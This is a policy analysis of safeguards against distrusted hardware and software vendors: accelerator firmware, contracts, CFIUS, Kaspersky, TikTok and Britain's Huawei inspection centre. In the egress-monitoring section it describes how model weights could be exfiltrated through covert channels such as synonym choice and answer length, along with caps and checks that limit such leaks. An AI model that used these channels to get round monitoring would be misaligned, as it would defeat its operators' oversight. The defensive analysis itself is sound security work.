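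For an accelerator buyer, the gap between finding flaws and fixing them could be wider in firmware than in open software. Inspectors can use AI to reconstruct something like source code from a binary, but they can't compare the result with the original, and if the vendor has encrypted the file, they may have nothing to analyse. Only the vendor can sign a repair, so a ministry could find many flaws in its firmware and be unable to fix any of them. With an open driver, it could write the repair itself and install its own build.

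AI also helps attackers compare an update with the previous version and work out which flaw it repairs, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A ministry that freezes its firmware for a year is therefore taking a bigger risk than it would have a few years ago, especially if outsiders can send requests to its machines. With cheaper inspection, it can do better by examining each update quickly and then installing it. But the savings will be smallest for firmware, because neither company gives inspectors the source code.

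## What can contracts, audits and monitoring catch?

A ministry that can't read its accelerators' firmware can still restrict the vendor's conduct by contract and monitor what the machines send out. Each measure is weak without the other. A contractual ban on remote logins achieves little if nobody records logins, and if the contract has no such ban, recording a strange login gives the ministry little hold over the vendor.

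### What a breach would look like

Contracts for sensitive equipment usually contain some version of these terms:

| Term | What a breach looks like | Who could notice, and when | What the buyer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote access without approval | An engineer abroad logs in unannounced | The operator, within minutes, if every login passes through its own gateway | Cut the connection, but not recover copied files |
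| Local staff | A local engineer secretly follows orders from head office | Colleagues, possibly never | Remove the engineer |
| Audit rights | The vendor delays a visit or withholds a document | The auditor, at once | Stop paying or stop using the machines |
| Incident notice | The vendor learns of a break-in and says nothing | Often only the vendor's staff, until somebody talks | Demand a penalty, too late for a quick response |
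| Source-code escrow | The deposited code is incomplete or out of date | Whoever tries to compile it | Demand the rest, if the vendor is still cooperating |
| Penalties | The vendor refuses to pay | The buyer, at once | Keep a deposit, or sue |
| Termination | The vendor won't help with the handover | The buyer, at once | Run the machines without support, or replace them |

A buyer can easily tell when a vendor refuses an audit or a payment, but it will struggle to notice an engineer with divided loyalties or a break-in that the vendor keeps quiet about. The buyer is more likely to lose data through these hidden breaches.

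In source-code escrow, the vendor leaves a copy of its code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the buyer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The buyer could use that code to maintain a driver, but to repair firmware it would also need the vendor's signing key. The vendor has a good reason to withhold the key, since anyone holding it could write firmware for its other customers' machines.

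US enforcement records show how such terms fail. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks and often approves them on conditions. Its enforcement page lists nine penalties from 2018 to 2024. One company had to keep a security director on its board, but its majority shareholders forced out all the independent directors and left the post empty. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million. Another firm failed to keep protected information on a separate network and received only a letter, a response CFIUS generally reserves for limited, accidental violations that did no harm.

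A third company twice failed to keep a notice about its foreign ownership on its website. CFIUS fined it $990,000, counting the length of the violations against it. Anyone visiting the website could have seen the problem, but even a visible breach can last a long time if nobody is responsible for checking.

### Watching what leaves the building

Egress monitoring means inspecting and limiting the traffic that leaves a data centre. It works best when there is little traffic to inspect, so the operator first isolates the network by connecting the accelerators and their servers only to each other and to a single gateway. The management controllers need to be isolated in the same way.

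The gateway then applies an allow-list of permitted destinations and formats, and blocks everything else. For a ministry's question-answering system, the list might permit only plain text of up to 5,000 characters, sent to the ministry's own web server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every outgoing message also match an incoming request. Malicious firmware then can't start a transfer without an outside accomplice to send requests, and identity checks on users make that accomplice easier to trace.

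For some data flows, the operator can install a one-way gateway, often called a data diode. It has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. A diode could let updates into a sealed network without letting any data out. A single diode can't handle a clerk's questions, because the clerk needs an answer. The operator would have to add a second one-way link for answers and inspect what passes along it.

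Vendor telemetry, the performance and fault data that equipment reports to its maker, is harder to inspect. If the vendor's software encrypts a report before sending it, the operator sees only its destination, size and time. The gateway can try to decrypt, read and re-encrypt the traffic, but the software may block connections through such a gateway or encrypt the contents twice. The operator then has to block the report or trust it. A contract can require the vendor's tools to write telemetry to a local file in a readable, documented format, so that the operator can check the file and forward only what the vendor needs.

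Readable traffic can also hide data. A compromised driver could send one bit at a time by choosing between two synonyms in an answer, or by making the answer slightly longer or shorter. Inspectors may never notice either change. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting valuable AI models, recommends looking for such hidden signals but relies on a physical limit on outgoing data in case the search fails.

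### A leak of one megabit per second

Imagine that a hidden program sends out one megabit (a million bits) per second and nobody notices. In a day it moves

1,000,000 × 86,400 ÷ 8 = 10.8 billion bytes, or 10.8 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A leak of 1 megabit per second would copy all of it out in about 13 days while using 0.01% of a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator of a busy commercial cloud could easily miss a leak that small.

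If the ministry's staff receive 10,000 answers a day of about three kilobytes each, the system has to send out only 30 megabytes a day. The operator could therefore cap outgoing data at 100 megabytes a day, with the limit enforced by hardware from a supplier it trusts. Stealing the model would then take at least 1,400 days, or nearly four years, however the thief disguised the traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the method of attack doesn't matter because nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre.

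A thief could first shrink the model to 35 gigabytes by rounding each parameter to four bits, usually with a modest loss of quality, and the theft would then take 350 days. But the operator can compress the model's answers, and text generally compresses much better than model weights. If the answers shrank to a third of their size, the operator could cut the limit on outgoing traffic to a third as well, and stealing the smaller model would again take nearly three years. *Verifying LLM Inference* reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its models.

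The cap works only if the model is much larger than the answers people need from it, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges. A cloud can't set a tight limit without hurting its customers if it sends out video or serves thousands of them. Citizens' files are also small enough to leak under the cap. If the ministry's system leaves 70 megabytes of its daily allowance unused, it could send out 7,000 files of ten kilobytes each every day. A ministry running a freely downloadable model has little reason to worry about theft of the model. To protect the files, it has to rely mainly on the allow-list, the format checks and the matching of answers to requests.

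Network isolation doesn't prevent corrupted answers or a timed shutdown, because neither needs outgoing traffic. It also slows support, since the vendor's engineers have to come in person and every update has to arrive on a disk or through a one-way link. Monitoring network traffic doesn't help if the vendor stops sending parts. The buyer would be better protected by a stock of spares already paid for and stored on site, because the vendor's home state can no longer withhold them.

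### T-Mobile's late reports

T-Mobile US, an American mobile operator majority-owned by the German company Deutsche Telekom, accepted a national security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 so that it could merge with a rival, Sprint. According to CFIUS, between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile broke the agreement by failing to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data, and it didn't report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS sent a penalty notice in 2023, settled on $60 million in 2024 and made the case public that August. The penalty was CFIUS's largest ever, and naming the company broke with its usual secrecy, as BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) notes.

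T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), it said that the problems had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data had never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner". But CFIUS said that delays in reporting had held up its investigation and that the violations had harmed national security.

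CFIUS doesn't say who discovered the incidents, but its complaint about late reports suggests that it relied on T-Mobile to report them. The US government had accepted German ownership and wanted T-Mobile to control access to particular data. Better monitoring could have addressed that concern, because a log of every access can show whether the company did so. The agreement gave officials a clear rule to enforce, and T-Mobile has since worked with them to improve its compliance. Still, at least a year and a half passed between the last violation and the penalty notice, and the penalty was less than 0.1% of the company's 2024 revenue.

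### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, launched a transparency programme after the United States removed its products from federal computers in 2017. In November 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where officials and customers could examine its source code and updates, and began moving data processing to Switzerland. It later opened more centres, including one in Malaysia. By 2024 it was storing and processing threat data from North American users on Swiss servers.

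These measures did not save Kaspersky's American business. In August 2021, the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to investigate. Commerce told the company in October 2023 that it planned a ban, and Kaspersky offered further safeguards the following January. Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), signed that June, rejected them and banned new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September.

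The published decision on Kaspersky is based on what the company could do and what Russia could order it to do, and doesn't cite any malicious code in its products. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, and Kaspersky didn't dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's security service, the FSB. It offered to change its American staff and operations, but employees in Russia would still have had access to the technical systems. Its rules on handling data were internal policies that its leaders could change at any time.

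A code review could have addressed some of these concerns, because reviewers might find a deliberate flaw. But the Department of Commerce also worried that Kaspersky might withhold updates from chosen customers, leaving them open to attack. Reviewers can't examine an update that never arrives, so a customer would have to compare the updates it receives with those sent to customers elsewhere, and it might discover the omission only after an attack. The Department also feared that Kaspersky could tell Russian hackers which devices had which weaknesses, which no inspection of the product would reveal because Kaspersky wouldn't need to put anything harmful in its code.

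Kaspersky's departure from the American market shows how much power an update system gives a vendor. In September 2024 the company used its software to replace its antivirus product with another firm's, UltraAV, on many customers' computers. Some customers complained that they had not agreed to this, though Kaspersky said it had emailed them beforehand.

A ministry can run accelerators for months without an outside connection, whereas antivirus software like Kaspersky's needs frequent outside updates to be useful. Isolating the accelerators would therefore address much of the concern about stolen data, but it wouldn't change which government can give the vendor orders.

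### Project Texas and its replacement

TikTok, ByteDance's video app, offered the most elaborate set of conditions of the three. Under what became known as Project Texas, it set up a separate American subsidiary in July 2022 to handle sensitive data and decisions about content. An independent board would report to CFIUS rather than to ByteDance, according to Lawfare. TikTok sent the US government its final proposal in August 2022, and a federal appeals court later described the terms in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024):

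- The government could approve or reject the subsidiary's key managers.
- Personal data about American users would stay out of ByteDance's reach except under limited-access rules. Public posts, certain technical data and whatever users had agreed to share could still go to ByteDance.
- The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the source code, finishing its first review within 180 days.
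- The government could order a temporary shutdown if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data.

TikTok voluntarily carried out parts of the plan, but the government rejected it. Some data would still go to China, and ByteDance's executives could still direct the American business. Officials also said they lacked both the visibility and the resources to monitor compliance, and did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. They argued that even if Oracle could verify every line of code, China could exert influence through commercial features of the app that a code review wouldn't identify.

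Journalists and former employees, rather than auditors, supplied the public evidence of problems. *Forbes* reported that ByteDance employees had misused American users' data even after the new subsidiary existed. Former employees said colleagues had shared such data on internal systems that ByteDance staff in China could access. The court said its decision didn't depend on the press reports. It also noted that the government had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but thought this might be because the government could see so little.

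That reasoning is hard for any vendor to answer, because poor monitoring can account for the lack of evidence. But it isn't unreasonable, since weak monitoring can miss problems just as a weak search of a chip can miss backdoors. With stricter terms, monitoring could have answered the objection about data flows, but not the one about trust. The D.C. Circuit accepted that TikTok's measures gave some protection, but in December 2024 it upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American operations or face a ban.

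The Supreme Court also upheld the law, in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), published that September, announced a deal under which Oracle would store American users' data and "independently monitor" operations. The new joint venture took over in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and three investors held 45% between them, including Oracle, which is therefore monitoring a business it partly owns.

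Gordon (2026) observes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the deal looks much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years before. The main change was in ownership and control. ByteDance companies still manage advertising and online shopping. The Center for American Progress argues in *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* that this is probably the kind of continuing relationship the law forbids. The think tank FDD (2026) wants Congress to demand more openness about the TikTok venture's ties to ByteDance, including the licence for its recommendation algorithm. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in TikTok's competitors allege that the deal lets ByteDance continue to take American users' data.

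Outsiders have had little chance to check the venture's safeguards. In May 2026 Senator Markey complained in *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026) that the venture had disclosed little about them after more than four months. In *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS* (2026), he asked whether Oracle's employees would review the source code at all. In July the Justice Department nonetheless concluded that federal employees could use the app on government devices. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) relies on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for its facts about the safeguards. The White House budget office lifted the ban on 10 August (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

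The US government rejected TikTok's 2022 proposal but accepted much the same safeguards after a change of owner, without publishing any new evidence that the monitoring worked. A third country buying accelerators can't rely on a change of owner in the same way. It could require a local company to own the data centre, but Huawei or Nvidia would still write and sign the firmware.

### What the vendor's government can still do

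Huawei or Nvidia can sign a promise to refuse secret access, but the Chinese and US governments are not parties to the contract. If the law at home compels a vendor to help its government, the vendor must break either the contract or the law. In a case about Chinese-controlled telecom companies, the D.C. Circuit accepted that officials couldn't "reliably detect surreptitious, state-sponsored efforts at evasion". Many commercial contracts also excuse a company from delivering when a government forbids it, so a vendor that stops sending spare parts under an export ban might owe the buyer nothing.

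A buyer can negotiate a contract that removes that excuse, or one that holds back part of the price in a local bank until the support period ends. That money might then pay for replacement machines. But damages can't restore secrecy once a foreign intelligence agency has obtained a citizen's medical history or a model has been stolen.

Defenders of contracts reply that terms make misconduct riskier and create a record. A rule on remote access, for example, makes an unexpected login a breach, so the vendor can't excuse it as routine maintenance and the ministry doesn't have to prove that anybody was spying. Audits and local staff also mean that the vendor has to hide wrongdoing from more people, any of whom might talk, as TikTok's former employees did. When a government publishes a breach, as CFIUS did with T-Mobile, other buyers can take it into account.

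This is a good reason to insist on such terms, which help most against careless engineers, commercial temptation and minor requests from officials in the vendor's home country. The threat of a penalty would restrain the home state much less in a serious crisis, when that state would care least about the vendor's lost sales.

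## What did Britain learn from inspecting Huawei telecom equipment?

In 2010 Britain began the fullest public test of conditional admission, letting Huawei continue to supply the country's phone and broadband networks as long as inspectors with security clearance could examine the equipment and read its source code. The inspectors worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. Over the next ten years they found serious faults in Huawei's software, which British officials blamed on poor engineering rather than on the Chinese state. In 2020 a change to an American export rule led Britain to abandon most of the arrangement within two months.

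### A laboratory that the supplier owned

Huawei's British subsidiary owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and Huawei paid for it. To prevent the company from assessing its own products, the British government controlled what the centre examined and who ran it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered to national security. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and permanent employees needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

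In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board to judge whether the centre was independent and competent. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mainly from ministries and telecom operators. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed, according to the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

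Each year the government paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with HCSEC. The auditors looked at the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, but not its technical work, which the NCSC reviewed itself. Their findings were mostly minor. In 2019 three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. It was also late renewing the letter that gave the centre's managing director authority over money and staff. The Board concluded that none of this had damaged the centre's work, but complained that "a contractual matter" had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The late deliveries suggest that a supplier that owns the laboratory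 can slow its work without refusing any request.

HCSEC had unusually good access. In 2018 it moved to a larger building, which Huawei's headquarters approved to hold all of the company's source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Staff there built copies of operators' networks to test products in the configurations customers used.

When the inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the full details, as they did in 2019. That right would be more useful today, because under China's two-day reporting rule a foreign inspector's findings could reach the Chinese state before the customer has a fix.

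### Ten years of evaluations

The centre had 39 staff at the end of both 2019 and 2020. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. In the table, a "network evaluation" is a study of several Huawei products as one operator used them together, and a "build" is one compiled version of a product. Each Board report covers the previous year's technical work.

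| Year of work | Product evaluations | Network evaluations | Binary equivalence verified | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | 1 product | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | 1 product | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | 8 builds | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | 8 builds | No overall improvement in software quality |

The fall in 2020 was largely due to the pandemic, because staff could do the most sensitive work only inside the building.

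In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that HCSEC's work gave assurance that Britain had sufficiently reduced any national security risks from Huawei. The Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance", and the Board used the same phrase in 2019 and 2020. It didn't repeat the phrase in 2021, when the NCSC expected to be able to give better assurance if a new telecoms security law worked as intended.

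The Board had been most confident when its inspectors had the least complete evidence. In 2011, HCSEC first tried to establish binary equivalence, proof that the software in the networks came from the source code it had read. The attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to send the full code, and by December 2017 it had replaced the earlier deliveries for all the older products. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

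The full code also revealed that Huawei's own engineers couldn't reliably compile the same source into the same file. The NCSC and HCSEC asked Huawei to investigate four products from different parts of the company, and all four had this fault. After much work on both sides, one of the four could be built repeatably by the end of 2017. British inspectors had therefore spent about seven years reading source code without being able to show that it was the code running in British networks.

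By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds, and Huawei had promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei still treated equivalence as a special project for Britain rather than a routine part of building software.

Huawei also added to the inspectors' work by supplying multiple versions of its software. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station software, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a single global product, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on any findings from inspectors in other countries.

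### What was wrong with the software

Some of the faults were basic. In programming languages such as C, certain functions copy data without checking whether it fits in the memory allotted. An attacker who sends an overlong message can then overwrite adjacent memory and sometimes take control of the device. The company's rules required developers to use safer versions of these functions that make the check, but in 2018 HCSEC found that Huawei's 4G base station software still used the unsafe ones widely. In some places developers had redefined a safe function to run the unsafe one, so a reviewer skimming the code would have seen the approved name. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

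Another problem was an old operating system from an outside supplier. Mainstream support for it ended in 2020, but Huawei had built it into a very large number of circuit boards without planning for that date. Huawei did not notice the problem until the NCSC pointed it out, and work on the networks began 18 months later. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left 25% to fix.

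In 2019 HCSEC also found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, which attackers could reach from the customer's side of the network. Huawei issued a patch on time, but it included a new command that turned off the product's other layers of defence. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) described this as "a complete lack of security awareness". Huawei had fixed all the original vulnerabilities by the end of 2020.

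The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It knew of no case in which anyone had exploited that year's set of vulnerabilities in Britain, and it said the operators' network design made attacks harder. These findings are stronger evidence than the lack of such reports about Ascend chips, because a skilled team with access to source code had spent years looking. They don't prove that Huawei never hid anything, since HCSEC had matched the source code to the running software for only a few products. A hostile state also might not have needed a backdoor, because it could have exploited the many ordinary flaws.

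### An American rule and a British decision

The British government knew of these faults when it decided, on 28 January 2020, to let operators keep using Huawei equipment. The NCSC (2020) advised operators to limit the equipment and to use it only under a plan the NCSC had approved. The main limits were a ban from the network core, which directs traffic, and a cap of 35% in the access network, which connects customers.

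The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List of restricted companies in May 2019. NCSC analysts thought Britain could manage the consequences. The restrictions covered most foreign-made goods only if more than 25% of their content was controlled American technology. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could design substitutes for many American components.

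On 15 May 2020 Washington closed that route by widening the foreign direct product rule. Factories now needed an American licence to send Huawei the chips it had designed if they made them with American equipment, or if Huawei had designed them with American software, however little American content the chips contained. The NCSC considered four things that might happen next:

- Huawei could break the American rule. The company said it wouldn't, and if it did, Washington might respond with an order that stopped it from supporting even the equipment Britain already had.
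- It could redesign its products around other companies' chips. This would be risky engineering for a company with Huawei's record, and the United States could easily tighten the rule again.
- It could make chips with little or no American technology. The NCSC thought this would normally take decades, and HCSEC would then have to inspect unfamiliar design tools as well as the products.
- Washington could relent, which seemed unlikely.

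If Huawei kept supplying Britain lawfully under the new rule, its products would therefore be harder to inspect than the old ones. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in them would be "extremely challenging" and "may be impossible".

The rule also affected the inspectors, because HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List too. Huawei might have needed an American licence to send products, designs or compiled code to its own laboratory in Banbury. On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but which Huawei still indirectly owned.

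On 14 July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove their existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The decision was closely linked to the American rule. A clause in the UK government's *Draft Designated Vendor Direction* would have barred Huawei equipment whose manufacture or supply chain had changed because of that rule, except in fibre broadband.

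The exception for fibre followed the NCSC's advice. Britain had only two large suppliers of fibre access equipment, Huawei and Nokia, and the NCSC thought that depending on Nokia alone would be more dangerous than keeping Huawei for a few more years. The UK government draft also gave operators until the end of March 2021 to stop having Huawei run any part of their networks.

The NCSC's published analysis supports the purchase ban better than the removal deadline. The NCSC had considered removing Huawei equipment from all Britain's networks and found that the danger of doing so quickly "far outweighed" the risk of leaving it in place. Ministers avoided much of that danger by limiting removal to 5G and allowing seven years, but they also went further than the inspectors' evidence required. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributed the reversal to the sanctions, the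 pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. Fortune's *Vodafone-Three merger could be the key to address UK 5G connectivity challenges* (2024) mentions intense pressure from President Trump.

### Taking the equipment out

Removal was difficult because the operators depended heavily on Huawei. BT told a UK Parliament committee that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio network. Most of BT's early 5G equipment was also Huawei's, because it had to work with the existing 4G equipment. Huawei supplied about a third of Vodafone's radio network.

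The deadline set in July 2020 became legally binding in October 2022, when the UK government issued directions to 35 operators. According to the government's *Huawei legal notices issued*, it also relaxed two interim deadlines because some operators had warned that rushing could cause outages. One change gave operators until the end of 2023, instead of January 2023, to remove Huawei from their network cores. BT missed the later date too, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). In October 2024 a minister said that two deadlines remained, one at the end of 2025 and the other at the end of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Huawei*, 2024).

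BT has since removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network, its technology chief said in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). Ericsson now supports BT's core and shares the radio network equally with Nokia. Tarre (2026) reports in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that replacement has taken longer than expected across the industry, and cites a connectivity specialist who thinks the work has held back 5G performance in London.

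Outsiders can't easily tell whether every operator is on schedule. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, for a list of breaches by the four largest mobile companies. Ofcom replied that it held no such list and that the science ministry would have the information (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom collects progress reports from operators but passes them to the minister, who decides whether anyone has broken the rules.

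The government estimated that the ban would cost about £2 billion and delay 5G by two years, and by late 2024 BT alone had spent an extra £500 million, according to Fortune. Britain has also become more dependent on the suppliers that remain. TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree's £2bn UK network refresh* describes the market as increasingly a duopoly of Ericsson and Nokia.

### Did the inspections work?

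In 2020 the Oversight Board called the discovery of so many faults "an indication of the model working properly". Operators learned which products were weak and could protect them, and Huawei repaired most of the individual flaws that HCSEC reported. In 2020 it fixed all of them to the NCSC's satisfaction. The NCSC said it could give even limited assurance only because people in Britain understood the defects fairly well, thanks largely to HCSEC.

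The case against inspection is that the same kinds of fault kept coming back. The NCSC had repeatedly raised problems with software quality since 2011. In 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but by the end of 2019 the NCSC still hadn't seen a credible plan for the money. One product that had been through the improvement programme turned out to have significant vulnerabilities.

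Both sides have a point, because the inspectors had two jobs. They were good at finding faults in products that Britain already used and getting them fixed. They had much less success in making the next product better, which a buyer also needs if it expects to keep buying. HCSEC could report a problem and the NCSC could demand a repair, but the strongest penalty was to stop buying, which was hard to threaten while BT and Vodafone had so few alternatives. Huawei also sold worldwide and may have seen little reason to rebuild its engineering for one customer. The progress made in 2020 might have led to more lasting improvement, but the sanctions intervened first.

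Britain also had no equivalent centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so HCSEC's work showed that Huawei fell short of good practice, but not how it compared with its rivals. A government that rejects an inspected product for an uninspected one may know less about the faults in what it buys. The same would be true of a country that inspected Ascend chips but not Nvidia's, or the reverse.

### What carries over to accelerators

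The most useful lesson may be how long inspection takes. Even with a cooperative vendor, HCSEC needed about seven years to see the first product that could be built repeatably from its source code. The next Ascend generation is due in 2027, and Nvidia's product cycles are also short. A ministry that bought accelerators first and worked on binary equivalence afterwards could easily finish after the machines were obsolete. It would do better to make a matching build a condition of purchase, and to insist on the same version other customers receive so that several countries could share the inspection.

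Reviewing accelerator code should be easier than HCSEC's review of telecom code was. HCSEC struggled to recruit people who had the right skills and could pass security vetting, and AI tools can now do part of their work. Huawei has also published much of its accelerator software. But HCSEC received source code for the equipment it inspected, and neither Huawei nor Nvidia appears to offer source code for accelerator firmware. Without it, even a large, well-equipped team would do a weaker inspection than HCSEC did.

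Britain learned little about finding hidden circuits, because HCSEC worked mainly on software. When Huawei began changing components in 2019, the centre said it would need to put more effort and skill into hardware, which might reduce the number of products it could check.

Accelerators are easier to contain and remove than telecom equipment. Huawei's boards were scattered across the country, and engineers often had to visit them in person to fix the old operating system. A ministry's accelerators might all be in one building behind one gateway, so an attacker would find a flaw harder to reach, and replacing them wouldn't require work at thousands of sites. The ministry would still need somewhere else to run its models during the replacement, and moving software from one vendor's chips to another's can take a lot of work, so the ministry could become dependent on its vendor much as BT did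 on Huawei.

The danger from export rules applies almost fully to AI accelerators. In 2020 the NCSC worried about future Huawei products built on a hastily reorganised supply chain. Years of sanctions have reshaped the supply chain behind Huawei's current accelerators, so inspectors would face that problem from the start. Export rules could also hinder inspection of American chips, since a foreign laboratory might need an export licence to receive Nvidia's design files.

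A country setting up its own centre could at least avoid the legal problem HCSEC faced by making it independent of the vendor. That would keep the inspectors off the Entity List if the United States restricted the vendor. It wouldn't protect them if American officials treated handling the chip itself as a violation, as their 2025 warning about the Ascend 910C suggests they might.

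## How have other governments set conditions on distrusted suppliers?

Few governments have tried to read a supplier's source code, as Britain did. Most have chosen rules that need less expertise, and these rules differ mainly in what they restrict. India decides which suppliers may sell to its telecom operators. Germany is removing Huawei equipment from only some parts of its 5G networks. Lithuania lets power plants keep their Chinese equipment and buy more, but forbids Chinese companies to control it remotely.

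### India's approved suppliers

Since June 2021, Indian telecom operators have been allowed to connect new equipment only if the government trusts both the product and its source. The operator enters what it wants to buy on a government portal. The supplier then discloses its owners and the sources of the product's critical components. The National Cyber Security Coordinator decides, with the approval of a committee chaired by the deputy national security adviser. The committee also includes two people from industry and an independent expert.

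The rules don't name China or the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. But India had already left both companies out of its 5G trials that May, and the private operators built their 5G networks mainly with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Operators could keep the Chinese equipment they already had, along with its maintenance contracts and updates, but needed permission to upgrade a network with more of it. This kept costs down and meant that older equipment still received updates from companies the government was unlikely to approve for new equipment.

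The questions about components would help a buyer of accelerators. An honest application for Huawei's Ascend 910C would have disclosed its Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory, which outsiders found only by taking the chip apart.

A rejected supplier would mainly have to rely on the courts, and Indian judges have ruled both for and against companies in other disputes over security clearance. In 2023 the Supreme Court overturned a ban on a television channel because the government had shown its reasons only to the judges, in a sealed envelope. In 2025 the Delhi High Court upheld the withdrawal of a Turkish airport company's clearance on evidence the company hadn't seen.

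India chose a technical test for internet-connected security cameras. Since April 2025, every manufacturer, domestic or foreign, has had to submit hardware, software and source code to an approved laboratory. Reuters reported that by late May the laboratories had finished testing for only about a tenth of the 342 pending applications. Many governments prefer to ask about a supplier's ownership, perhaps because they can check it much faster than code.

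### From advice to law in the European Union

In January 2020 EU governments agreed on a "toolbox" of recommended measures for 5G security, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network. The toolbox was voluntary, and by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used legal powers to restrict such suppliers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, would replace the advice with binding rules for energy, transport, health and other critical sectors as well as telecoms. As the Commission drafted it in January, the procedure has five main steps:

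1. The Commission or at least three member states ask for a risk assessment of a supply chain, which takes up to six months.
2. The Commission may designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern.
3. It identifies "key ICT assets", the equipment whose failure or compromise would do the most damage.
4. It bans high-risk suppliers' components from those assets, or imposes milder conditions on the companies that use them.
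5. It publishes a list of high-risk suppliers, meaning companies based in a designated country or controlled from one.

The criteria for designating a country fit China closely. They include laws that make companies report vulnerabilities to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, a lack of effective courts, and hacking campaigns from the country's territory. None of the specific criteria covers the risk that a government might order its companies to stop supplying Europe, which is a large part of the worry about American suppliers.

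A company would have the right to a hearing before the Commission listed it, but only on where it is based and who controls it, not on whether its products are safe. It could pay a fee to apply for an exemption, and the Commission would have to decide within nine months. The company would have to offer clear evidence of safeguards that ensure "the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference" by its home state. It is hard to see how Huawei could prove that while Chinese law requires it to assist intelligence agencies.

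The milder conditions in the fourth step are an unusually complete official list of ways to admit a supplier conditionally. The Commission could forbid data transfers and remote processing abroad, require staff vetted by national authorities, or make companies buy from more than one supplier. It could also require independent audits of technical measures such as dividing up networks, disabling remote access, monitoring traffic, and testing hardware and software. For most of these conditions, a company that broke one could be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. A company that used banned components could be fined up to 7%.

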